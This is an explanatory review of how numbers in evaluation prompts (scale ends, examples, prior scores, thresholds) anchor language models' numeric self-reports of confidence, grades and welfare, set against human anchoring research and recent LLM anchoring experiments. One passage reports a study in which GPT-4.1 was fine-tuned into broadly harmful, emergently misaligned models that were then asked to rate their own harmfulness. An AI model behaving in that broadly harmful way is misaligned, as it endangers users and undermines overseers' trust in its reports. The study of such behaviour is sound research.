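# Anchoring of language model self-reports to numbers supplied in evaluation prompts

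## What is a numeric self-report, and how do numbers get into the question?

A numeric self-report is a number that a language model gives when asked about itself, its state or its own work. Researchers and companies collect these numbers to decide how far to trust a model's answers, whether its work is good enough to use and, more recently, whether it is in a state resembling a good mood. The question usually contains numbers too, such as the ends of a scale, an example or a score from an earlier round. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen. They call this effect anchoring and the number an anchor. If a model's self-reports move in the same way, they partly reflect the numbers in the question.

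### How a model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model produces numbers in the same way as any other text. The number "7" is one token, and "85" is one or two, depending on the vocabulary. Nothing in this procedure requires a stated number to correspond to an internal state of the model, so experiments have to test whether it does.

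Anchoring is possible because of the terms to the right of the bar in that formula. They include the elicitation prompt, which is all the text the model sees when the evaluator asks for the number, including instructions, examples, and earlier turns of the conversation. Any of this text can change the probabilities of the digits, but usually nobody has checked how much a given piece of it does.

Some evaluators read the probabilities directly instead of picking one digit. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had models rate their own states from 0 to 9 and used the probability-weighted average of the ten digits as the rating. This average can show shifts that don't change the printed digit. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 6.6. If a change in the prompt moves those probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48, the rating falls to 6.52, although 7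 is still the most probable digit.

The confidence a model states, called verbal confidence, differs from the probability it assigns to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single digit, recorded the probability of the chosen digit, and in a separate call asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The experimenter measures the answer probability, such as 0.8 on option 2, while the model outputs the verbal confidence, such as "80", which has its own probability distribution. Across four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, on two sets of questions, the rank correlation between verbal confidence and the rescaled answer probability ranged from −0.11 to 0.51.

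### What evaluators ask for, and why

Confidence is the most commonly requested numeric self-report. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, write that it is used to decide when a model should decline to answer, to trigger a second attempt after a low-confidence one, and to tell users how much to trust a response. It is popular partly because outsiders have no access to the token probabilities of many widely used models, as Kumaran points out, so they have to rely on stated confidence.

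A model can also give a numeric self-report by grading its own work. A language model that grades text, its own or another's, is called a judge model, and companies now build judge models into production systems. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), judge models filter content, supply scores for further training and decide whether a draft needs another revision. A grade is a self-report in the strict sense only when the judge is grading its own output. The judges in the paper's experiment graded texts by a different model, so its results apply to self-grading only by analogy.

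Ratings of mood and traits are newer. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", and asked matching questions about interest, focus and impulsivity. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, partly with numbers, and they propose such ratings as a signal about a model's safety.

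Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also asks about welfare. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September, describes automated interviews in which the model rated its sentiment about its own circumstances on a 7-point scale. In other interviews, the model gave a probability of 25 to 35% that it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count in their own right. Anthropic says it asks because it cannot rule out that Claude has morally relevant experiences, and because a model with a stable psychology may be safer. The November card for the next version also includes a welfare assessment, in which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "few surprises".

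In each case, the self-report should measure a target quantity as it stood before the question. For confidence, this is normally the probability that the answer is correct. Anyone with an answer key can check it over many answers, since about 80% of those marked "80" should be right. For marks, human graders can supply a comparison. Mood has no answer key, so Martorell and Bianchi used probes, which are simple functions that estimate a state from the model's internal activations. They averaged the estimates over the response the model wrote before the rating question. The timing matters because reading the question changes the activations.

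### Where the numbers come from

The ends of the scale are the hardest numbers to keep out of a question. Dai and Wang ask for an integer between a lower bound, defined as no confidence, and an upper bound, defined as absolute certainty. Many scales also label values between the ends. On Anthropic's, 1 is highly negative, 4 is neutral and 7 is highly positive. Kapetanovic and colleagues divided a scale from 0 to 5 into six bands running from "unacceptable" to "excellent". A question can contain numbers even when it calls for a verbal answer. Kumaran's main confidence question offered ten verbal classes with a numeric range beside each, such as 0.8–0.9 for "Highly likely".

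A threshold is a number at which an outcome changes. In the grading scheme of Kapetanovic and colleagues, a text passes at 4.0, so giving a judge model the scheme also gives it the passing mark.

Numbers in example answers and format templates often go unnoticed because the prompt's writer thinks of the examples and templates as formatting. A template can mark where the number goes with a placeholder, or it can show a completed example such as "Score: 8". The completed example teaches the format slightly better, but it also puts an 8 in the prompt.

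Earlier scores and answers get into the question when software keeps them in the model's context. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe three ways this happens: a tag on a revised draft, a label passed down from a previous stage, and the result of an earlier round of self-evaluation. Their own prompt imitated the first, with a short block of metadata giving an attempt number and a "Prior score". The attempt number could also affect the answer, and the design cannot separate its effect from that of the score. Earlier answers can also build up in ordinary conversation, so that if an evaluator requests a mood rating after every turn, the fifth request follows four earlier ratings. Martorell and Bianchi prevented this by deleting each question and its answer before continuing the conversation.

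Finally, the question can suggest a number directly. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) includes factual questions that give the result of a spinner, 10 or 65, then ask whether the percentage of Asian countries in the UN is higher or lower, and then ask for an estimate. Researchers have used this format far more often for facts than for self-reports. The equivalent for a self-report would be "Is your confidence above or below 60?", followed by a request for the exact figure.

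### One confidence prompt in detail

The numeric question in Kumaran's study combines several of these routes in a few lines. It asks for an integer between 0 and 100 and explains that 0 means almost no chance of being correct, 100 means total certainty, and 70 means "moderately confident". It ends with a template in which the word CONFIDENCE stands in for the number, and repeats that the number must be between 0 and 100. The numbers 0 and 100 each appear three times, and 70, the only value between them, appears once.

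Testing whether the printed 70 drew answers toward it would require an unanchored control, the same question without the sentence containing the 70. Kumaran was studying something else and reports no such comparison. The verbal-class version of the question cannot serve as the control because it replaces the whole scale, not just the one example. The available results give little support to the idea that answers gathered around 70. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave 100 in 292 of its 296 valid answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard exam questions, although only 60% of those answers were correct. Attraction to 70 does not explain these results, but the 70 may still have affected other models. The results also do not prove that Gemma chose 100 because the prompt printed that number three times.

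Kumaran's main conclusions are also unlikely to be much affected by the 70 in the example. They rest on AUROC, which for confidence is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so an example that moved every rating closer to 70 without reordering them would change it only by creating ties. Such a shift would be a bigger problem for a study that treated the ratings as probabilities.

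### Four things that look like anchoring

Suppose an evaluator runs the control, and average confidence is 88 without the sentence that mentions 70, and 80 with it. The answers moved toward 70, but the shift could have more than one explanation.

Anchoring, in the sense that gives this subject its name, is a pull toward a number that carries no information about the right answer. The clean test is to give the model a number and tell it that the number came from a random-number generator. If the answers still move toward that number, they do so without a good reason.

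Some anchors are informative. If the prompt truthfully states that similar models get 70% of these questions right, it is reasonable for a model to lower its confidence. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an anchor should count as informative. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random from between 0 and 3.99, so the scores had no bearing on the quality of the text. But the prompt presented them as genuine earlier evaluations, and the judge models could not have detected that they were random. The researchers also note that earlier scores can help human raters when individual ratings are noisy. Such an experiment shows that the models' scores depend on earlier ones, which a company running a grading system needs to know, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason badly.

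A number in the prompt can also change how a model uses the response scale. The sentence in Kumaran's prompt defines 70 as moderate confidence, so a model that would otherwise have expressed moderate confidence as 85 may now express the same state as 70. Changing the ends of the scale has a similar effect. An answer of 80 is high on a scale from 0 to 100 but exactly in the middle of one from 60 to 100, which is why Dai and Wang convert every answer $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into $(c-l)/(u-l)$ before comparing scales. If the prompt only redefines 70, moderate answers should shift and totally certain ones should stay at 100, whereas a general pull toward 70 should lower the certain answers as well.

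The last pattern that can be mistaken for anchoring is a habit of giving round numbers that no prompt supplied. Dai and Wang's template names only the two ends of the scale, yet on a scale from 0 to 100 the three most common answers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's output. GPT-5.2 and the larger of two Qwen3 models most often gave 95, and two LLaMA-4 models most often gave 90, though neither number was in the template. Two other models most often gave 100, which was in the template, so it is hard to tell whether their answers came from habit or from the prompt. If an evaluator puts "90" in an example and gets many 90s back, the example may have caused none of them. The unanchored control distinguishes the two cases, because a model with this habit gives many 90s even without the example.

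### What a pull does to a measurement

A simple model makes the damage easier to see. Let $s$ be the number the model would have given without the anchor, $a$ the anchor, and $w$ the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. The reported number is then

$$r = (1-w)\,s + w\,a.$$

In this model, $w$ equals the anchoring index, the usual measure of the effect, which is the difference between answers after a high and a low anchor divided by the difference between the anchors. If $s = 90$ and $w = 0.25$, an evaluator who uses 70 as the example records a confidence of 85, and one who uses 95 records about 91. Both tested the same language model on the same question, so the six-point difference comes entirely from the wording of their prompts.

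Keeping the prompt fixed removes that disagreement but not the anchor's pull, and it can make the ratings look more reliable than they are. With an anchor of 70 and the same $w$, true differences of 40 points shrink to 30, and the random scatter between repeated runs also shrinks by a quarter. Evaluators often judge reliability by that raw scatter. The correlation between repeated runs would not improve, because signal and noise shrink together. At $w = 1$ the readings agree perfectly and carry no information. Whatever its cause, Gemma 4's run of 100s comes close to that limit. The ratings were almost identical, and their AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.502, where 0.5 is chance.

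The same caution applies to welfare ratings. Anthropic ran about 25 interviews for each question and had the interviewers vary their style, persona and follow-up questions, which tests whether the answers depend on how the questions are asked. The average rating of 4.41 may well reflect a mildly positive stance, but agreement across the interviews cannot show how much the printed 4 affected it, because every interview used the same 7-point scale with 4 as neutral. Comparing models only partly avoids this problem, because the effect of a shared anchor cancels out only if it shifts each model's ratings by the same amount.

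When a decision depends on a score, even weak anchoring can change it. With a pass mark of 4.0, a text that would have scored 4.1 fails if its score moves a tenth of the way toward an earlier score of 3.0, because it then gets 3.99.

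## How do supplied numbers move people's estimates and self-reports?

The spinner question about Asian countries in the UN is a variant of the best-known experiment on anchoring in people. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to estimate several percentages, including the share of UN members that are African countries. Before each estimate, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune that looked random but was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate of the African share was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce the effect.

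### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. For the wheel of fortune it is

$$\text{AI} = \frac{\text{median after high anchor} - \text{median after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}} = \frac{45-25}{65-10} \approx 0.36.$$

Ten extra points on the wheel added about 3.6 points to the typical estimate. Some studies of language models use a logarithmic version of this ratio, which suits quantities that span several orders of magnitude.

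Jacowitz and Kahneman also had a control group, which they called the calibration group, answer the same questions with no anchor, and set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of its answers. This made the anchors about equally unusual for every question, so the results could be pooled across questions with different units. A control group also makes it possible to measure how far each anchor moved the answers. Without one, an analyst could assume that both numbers on the wheel had equal weight, in which case the simple model in the previous section puts the unanchored estimate at $(25 - 0.364 \times 10)/(1 - 0.364)$, or about 34%. That assumption is doubtful, because Jacowitz and Kahneman found that high anchors moved estimates more than low ones.

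### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, move toward a more plausible value, and stop too soon. Part of their evidence came from an experiment that supplied no anchor, in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward from the result, but not nearly far enough.

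In a later version of this account, people adjust from the anchor only to the nearest edge of the range they find acceptable. Someone who thinks the African share lies between 20% and 50% will stop near 20% when adjusting up from 10%, and near 50% when adjusting down from 65%, even though their beliefs about Africa are the same in both cases. The account predicts that an anchor already inside the acceptable range should have no effect. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite an experiment on house prices that counts against this prediction. The actual listing price was $74,900 and the anchors ran from $65,900 to $83,900. Estimates still followed the anchors, although every anchor was a believable price.

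Adjustment should also take time, so hurried people should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one of them, a seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, but anchoring was no stronger. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. The researchers want to discard the current version of the model, but they still expect the most promising explanation to be some form of adjustment, perhaps one in which people move back and forth.

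People may also stay close to an anchor because they are averse to adjustments that seem extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) used the last digit of each participant's phone number to make the same adjustment look more or less extreme. Participants avoided adjustments that looked extreme, even though they could see that the cue was arbitrary. If self-reports work the same way, the width of a response scale could affect how far an answer moves from a number in the question.

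### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that comparing a quantity with an anchor changes which facts come to mind. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person considers whether it is about that long, and may think of the north-south extent of the United States. With an anchor of 200 miles, the person can answer by thinking only of the length of Louisiana. When the person then estimates the river's length, the facts that came to mind for the comparison are still the easiest to recall. On this account, the anchor changes what the person believes, at least for a moment.

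The facts people recall when comparing a quantity with an anchor should affect their next estimate less if that estimate is of a different quantity. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a dimension of a landmark was more or less than a given number, such as whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (the high anchor) or 25 metres (the low anchor). Some students then estimated the same dimension, and others estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. The high and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension stayed the same, but only 0.24 apart when it changed. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension should have made little difference. However, the experiment had only about eight people in each condition.

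Later tests have not supported this account. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using what they considered a signature test of selective accessibility, and a fifth using another method, and found no evidence for it in any of them. In the replication atlas kept by FORRT, an open-science group, the entry on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists only this replication of the original experiment and marks it as failed. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from the same category. If the comparison brings matching facts to mind, the examples should match the anchor too, but they did not.

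### Scale distortion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon (2012) argued that an anchor often changes how people use the response scale without changing what they believe about the object. For example, 300 metres seems short to someone who has just thought about 800 metres, so they will choose a larger number for the Eiffel Tower's height even though they picture the tower exactly as before.

This possibility is especially problematic for self-reports, as it was for the prompt that defined 70 as moderate confidence. A researcher comparing two ratings could conclude that a person had become less content when only the meaning of the numbers had changed. Asking the person to be more honest would not help, since both answers were honest.

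One way to test whether an anchor has changed a belief is to ask about the same thing on a second scale, on which no anchor was given. If the belief has changed, both answers should move. Frederick and Mochon found that a number changed people's answers on its own scale but not their related judgments on similar scales. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) describes another of their experiments, in which people gave similar estimates for the price of a camera whether they had compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device. Selective accessibility does not easily explain this result, because facts about GPS devices are little help in estimating what a camera costs.

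Bahník then tested whether a distorted scale could be the main cause of ordinary anchoring. For each of thirteen objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, 512 people in Prague saw a new random number from 1 to 1,000 on a display like a slot machine and judged whether the object was larger or smaller than that number of metres. They estimated the sizes, in the same order, only after finishing all thirteen comparisons. Twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate, which should have overwritten any distortion. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest still raised the estimates by about 234 metres, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The estimate given just before, which should have distorted the scale most, had a much smaller and less certain effect, equivalent to about 35 metres over a comparable range.

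This is good evidence against scale distortion as the main cause, but it does not rule it out. Participants may have formed an estimate during the comparison and remembered it, or remembered the anchor itself. Bahník also accepts that scale distortion is the best explanation for sequential anchoring, in which one estimate influences the next. Evaluators create the conditions for sequential anchoring when they ask for several ratings in a row on the same scale.

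It can be hard to tell whether an anchor changed people's beliefs or only their answers. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that doctors put the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 23% after a low anchor and 53% after a high one, but the treatments they chose did not differ. The anchor may have changed only the number they gave. Or it may have changed their beliefs substantially without affecting their decisions, because a 23% chance may already justify the same treatment as a 53% chance.

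### The number as a hint

People usually assume that a questioner mentions a number for a reason. Someone who hears "Is it more or less than 2,000 miles?" may reasonably guess that the answer is near 2,000. On this account, their belief changes too, and the effect should disappear once they know that the number is random or see that it is absurd.

Anchoring does not disappear altogether when the number is random or appears to be. The wheel of fortune looked random to the participants, and Bahník's slot machine really was random. However, many experiments give people good reason to treat the number as a hint. Röseler and colleagues presented the anchors as another participant's answers in the study with the seven-second limit, and as true upper or lower bounds in a study of river lengths. People who moved toward those numbers were at least partly using information, so the size of the effect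 in such studies is a poor guide to how far an irrelevant anchor would move the same people.

### Questions about one's own behaviour

People only partly know facts about rivers and buildings. They ought to know more about themselves, which could make their self-reports less prone to anchoring. Strack and Mussweiler expected that someone who knows her age would report it correctly, even after being asked whether she was older or younger than 40. If a number in the question does move a self-report, this suggests that the person is working out the answer rather than recalling it.

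Loftus (1975) interviewed 40 people who believed they were taking part in market research on headache products. One question asked how many other products they had tried and suggested possible answers. People who heard "1? 2? 3?" reported an average of 3.3 other products, while those who heard "1? 5? 10?" reported 5.2. They were not asked to compare themselves with these numbers, and nobody checked what they had tried, so we can't tell which group was more accurate. Loftus also described an experiment in which wording alone moved estimates. People asked how long a film was gave an average of 130 minutes, while people asked how short it was gave 100. An evaluator who changes both a number and the words around it therefore cannot be sure which one moved the answer.

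Response scales can have the same influence. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985) asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One group chose from categories ranging from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from categories ranging from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the first group, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% in the second. Two and a half hours is the same amount of time on both lists, so the difference is hard to explain by people using the scales differently. The usual explanation is that people assume the middle of the list is typical and place themselves relative to it.

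Ranges may also move people's answers to other questions as much as single numbers do. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* describes four experiments that compared a single anchor, such as a price of $1,000, with a range, such as $800 to $1,200. Both moved people's answers, with no significant difference in effect. Numeric ranges beside verbal labels, like those in Kumaran's main confidence question, are therefore worth testing as anchors.

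The most direct evidence on self-reports comes from Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*. They had people do something countable and immediately asked how much of it they had done. Most participants first said whether the count was more or less than an anchor, but four of the six studies included a control group that gave an estimate without this comparison. The table gives the average answers. The indices use these averages because the paper does not report medians.

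| What people estimated | True count | Anchors | After low anchor | No anchor | After high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams shown to them | 20 | 10 and 30 | 17.84 | 19.86 | 22.48 | 0.23 |
| Sums they solved | 22 | 11 and 33 | 16.46 | 15.87 | 29.17 | 0.58 |
| Sums they solved | 22 | −128 and 172 | 19.73 | not tested | 24.13 | 0.01 |
| Stairs they climbed | 23 | 11 and 35 | 19.87 | 23.21 | 28.00 | 0.34 |
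| Stairs they climbed | 23 | −31 and 77 | 25.30 | not tested | 34.54 | 0.09 |
| Mazes completed | 18 | 9 and 27 | 12.97 | 16.05 | 18.63 | 0.31 |

With believable anchors, the anchoring indices for stairs and mazes are close to the 0.36 from the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The effect was sometimes asymmetrical. In the first study of sums, the high anchor raised the average answer by about 13, while the low anchor made almost no difference. An evaluator who tried only the low anchor would have concluded that anchors didn't affect people's reports.

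Nobody can take −31 stairs as a hint about the true number, yet the two groups given impossible anchors for the staircase still gave answers about nine stairs apart, slightly more than with the believable anchors. The index fell to 0.09 only because the anchors were so much further apart, which is a reason to report the raw difference as well. The matching result for sums is much weaker. Cheek and colleagues excluded 66 of the 156 participants, mostly for reasons fixed in advance such as getting a sum wrong, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when they included everyone.

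The maze study tested whether self-knowledge protects against anchoring. One student in each pair solved 18 mazes while the other watched, and both then estimated how many the solver had completed. The anchors moved solvers' and observers' estimates by about the same amount, with no significant difference between the groups. This is only modest evidence that self-knowledge gives no protection, because each combination of role and anchor had between 31 and 34 students, and the study could have missed a moderate difference. The observers had also watched every maze, so they may have known the count almost as well as the solvers did.

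Anchors have affected people's judgments about themselves as well as their estimates of quantities such as the number of stairs. Cheek and colleagues cite one experiment in which anchors changed people's confidence in their own performance on a detection task, and another in which anchors changed people's predictions of how many anagrams they could solve. Tversky and Kahneman also found that the form of a question affects stated confidence. One group chose values for 24 uncertain quantities so that the odds of the true figure lying on a given side of each value were 9 to 1. A second group saw the median choices and stated the odds. Their median was only 3 to 1, which corresponds to 75% confidence instead of 90%. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the second group had started from even odds, or from the value in the question, and adjusted too little. Because the groups were made up of different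 people, some of the gap may reflect disagreement about the quantities.

A score can keep influencing people's estimates even after they learn that it is false. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave people invented feedback on how well they had told real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenter then explained that the feedback was completely false and asked them to estimate how many notes they had identified correctly. People who had received better feedback still gave higher numbers. This may not be anchoring in the strict sense, because the feedback may have changed how they thought about their ability.

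### Which effects replicate

Anchoring of factual estimates replicates very well. The first Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein (2014), repeated thirteen psychology experiments in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Four anchoring questions asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four effects replicated, and they were larger than in the original study. But the questions presented each anchor as a true statement, for example that the distance to New York was longer than 1,500 miles. This is therefore strong evidence that numbers in questions move answers, but much weaker evidence that irrelevant numbers do.

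Anchoring is a robust effect, but changing the answer format can weaken it. Röseler and colleagues found large anchoring effects when people typed a number, mixed results when they marked a position on a visual scale, and no significant effect when they chose between two options. The two-option study had only 60 participants, so it could have missed a small effect.

Arbitrary numbers have much less reliable effects on prices. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had people consider paying an amount taken from the last two digits of their social security number, and those with higher digits then offered more for ordinary goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found "very weak anchoring effects" for common goods and none for lotteries, according to their abstract as quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*. People may have no settled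 price in mind for such goods, so these experiments should have easily produced strong anchoring if uncertainty alone were enough to cause it.

The evidence for anchoring is weakest for numbers that people merely happen to see. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich (2008) reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020) found no reliable effects of this kind in three experiments. In an earlier experiment, numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice seemed to move price estimates, but that result also failed to replicate. A question like "Is your confidence above or below 60?" should therefore move people's answers much more than an unrelated 60 elsewhere on the page.

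## Do language models shift their factual estimates toward a number in the prompt?

Many language models shift their factual estimates toward a number in the prompt, and at least one small model almost copies it. Other models barely change their estimates when given the same kind of question. Whether a model has a stored answer explains much of this difference. This matters for self-reports because a model has no stored answer to a question about its own confidence or mood.

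### Early experiments

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) reported the first results in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, which tried several classic psychology experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3. Unlike people, GPT-3 showed either no anchoring effect or a reversed one, with lower estimates after a high anchor than after a low one.

A year later, Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun reported that anchoring was common in language models. But *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) points out that Lou and Sun's hints included facts and expert opinions. These anchors are informative, so a model that moved toward them may have been using evidence sensibly.

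Both of these studies looked at the answers the models printed. *Anchors in the Machine*, the source of the spinner question about Asian countries, looked at the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers. The anchors shifted the whole distribution, and the effect was robust in three of the models, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, which are all small and old by current standards.

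*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a 2025 study, asked several models for a price 20 times under each anchoring condition. The anchoring index was about 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same price in every run, but the anchors may still have affected them, because printed answers can miss such shifts. A price is also a judgment, so this result provides little evidence about factual estimates.

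### Eleven models on one set of questions

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions they built. Sixty of the questions follow the two-step format that Jacowitz and Kahneman used with people. The model is asked, for example, how many fjords Norway has and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500. It answers with one word, then gets the question again without the anchor and has to give a figure, with the first exchange still in the context.

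The researchers ran each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4.

The other 40 questions begin with an unrelated number. For example, one prompt begins with a slot machine stopping on 114, followed by a question about the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The researchers compared answers to these questions with and without the number, and counted a question as anchored if the difference was significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

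| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Stray-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.590 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.389 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
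| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Huang and colleagues put the usual anchoring index for people between 0.4 and 0.6. Most of the smaller models fall in that range or slightly above it. GPT-4o and the two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, fall below it.

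The larger models anchored less overall, but GPT-4o-mini had a higher average index on the two-step questions than Llama-3.1-8B or Falcon3-7B. The reasoning models had only a small advantage over GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 25.0% of all questions and GPT-4o on 27.3%, and GPT-4o did slightly better with stray numbers. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found reasoning models less prone to anchoring, in simulated price negotiations.

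Two features of the scoring probably make anchoring look more common than it was. The index for each question is an absolute value, so a reversed effect counts as anchoring. Effects of 0.3 and −0.3 on two questions would average 0.3 instead of zero. The score for stray numbers measures how far the answers changed, regardless of whether they moved toward the number. An odd sentence about a slot machine could change a very small model's answer without moving it toward 114. The stray-number results for the two smallest models, where more than 60% of questions counted as anchored, are therefore hard to compare with the failed replications of incidental anchoring in people.

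The choice of questions also favoured anchoring. The researchers wanted questions that common models could not already answer, and tested models to check this. Some of the two-step questions had no factual answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, later reviewed all 60 and rejected 24, 19 of which concerned matters such as personal preferences, bargaining or compensation. The SynAnchors results are good evidence that these eleven models can be anchored, but they overstate how often it would happen with ordinary factual questions.

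### The same number, labelled random or reliable

Jhang's own experiment is the most informative on factual questions because it presents the same numbers in two ways. Jhang took the 36 usable SynAnchors questions, wrote 24 more with checkable answers, and set aside ten of the 60 for development. The hypotheses and analysis rules were public before the main data collection began in October 2026.

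For each of the remaining 50 questions, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. If the truth was 100, the anchors were 150 and about 67. Each model answered five versions of the question in separate conversations:

- with no anchor, which is the unanchored control;
- with the high or the low anchor, described as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and followed by a higher-or-lower question;
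- with the high or the low anchor, described as coming from a reliable reference source.

One version of the prompt describes the number as random, making it an irrelevant anchor, and the other describes it as reliable, making it an informative one. Both versions use the same numbers, so any difference in how much they shift the estimates must come from the label and the wording around it.

Jhang measured the pull with a logarithmic anchoring index:

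$$\text{AI}_{\log} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}.$$

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the index compares the ratio of the estimates with the ratio of the anchors. The high anchor is always 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the low one, apart from rounding. Suppose a model estimates 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The index is then

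$$\frac{\ln(110/95)}{\ln(2.25)} = \frac{0.147}{0.811} \approx 0.18.$$

A model that ignored the anchors would score 0, and one that copied them would score 1. The logarithms make questions with very different answers comparable, because a 10% change counts equally whether the answer is 30 or 30 million. They also make the two anchors equally distant from the true answer, whereas on an ordinary scale 150 is 50 away from 100 but 67 is only 33 away.

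The models differed widely when the anchor was labelled random and they had to give a single number. Qwen3-8B, a small open model running without reasoning, had an average index of about 0.95. Its estimates after the high anchor were typically about 2.15 times its estimates after the low one, and copying the anchors would have given a ratio of 2.25. The average index for gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, was 0.04, which corresponds to a gap of about 3% between its high-anchor and low-anchor estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices.

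Jhang decided in advance that an index below 0.10, or a gap of about 8%, would be too small to matter much. Neither Sonnet 5.5 nor gpt-oss-120b showed a statistically significant shift toward the number in the prompt. Jhang notes that this does not prove there was no shift, and each model answered most versions of each question only once.

Qwen3-8B copied the number almost exactly, which is hard to defend as good reasoning. According to the prompt, the number came from a random-number generator, so it carried no information about the answer. The model might have treated the higher-or-lower question as a hint, as people sometimes do, but a hint would hardly justify an answer so close to the number.

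### What the label can reveal

Comparing the two labels also tests whether a model distinguishes good evidence from noise. Jhang subtracts the index for random anchors from the index for reliable ones and calls the result source selectivity. A careful reasoner who did not know the answer would ignore the random number and rely heavily on the reliable one, so their selectivity would be close to 1.

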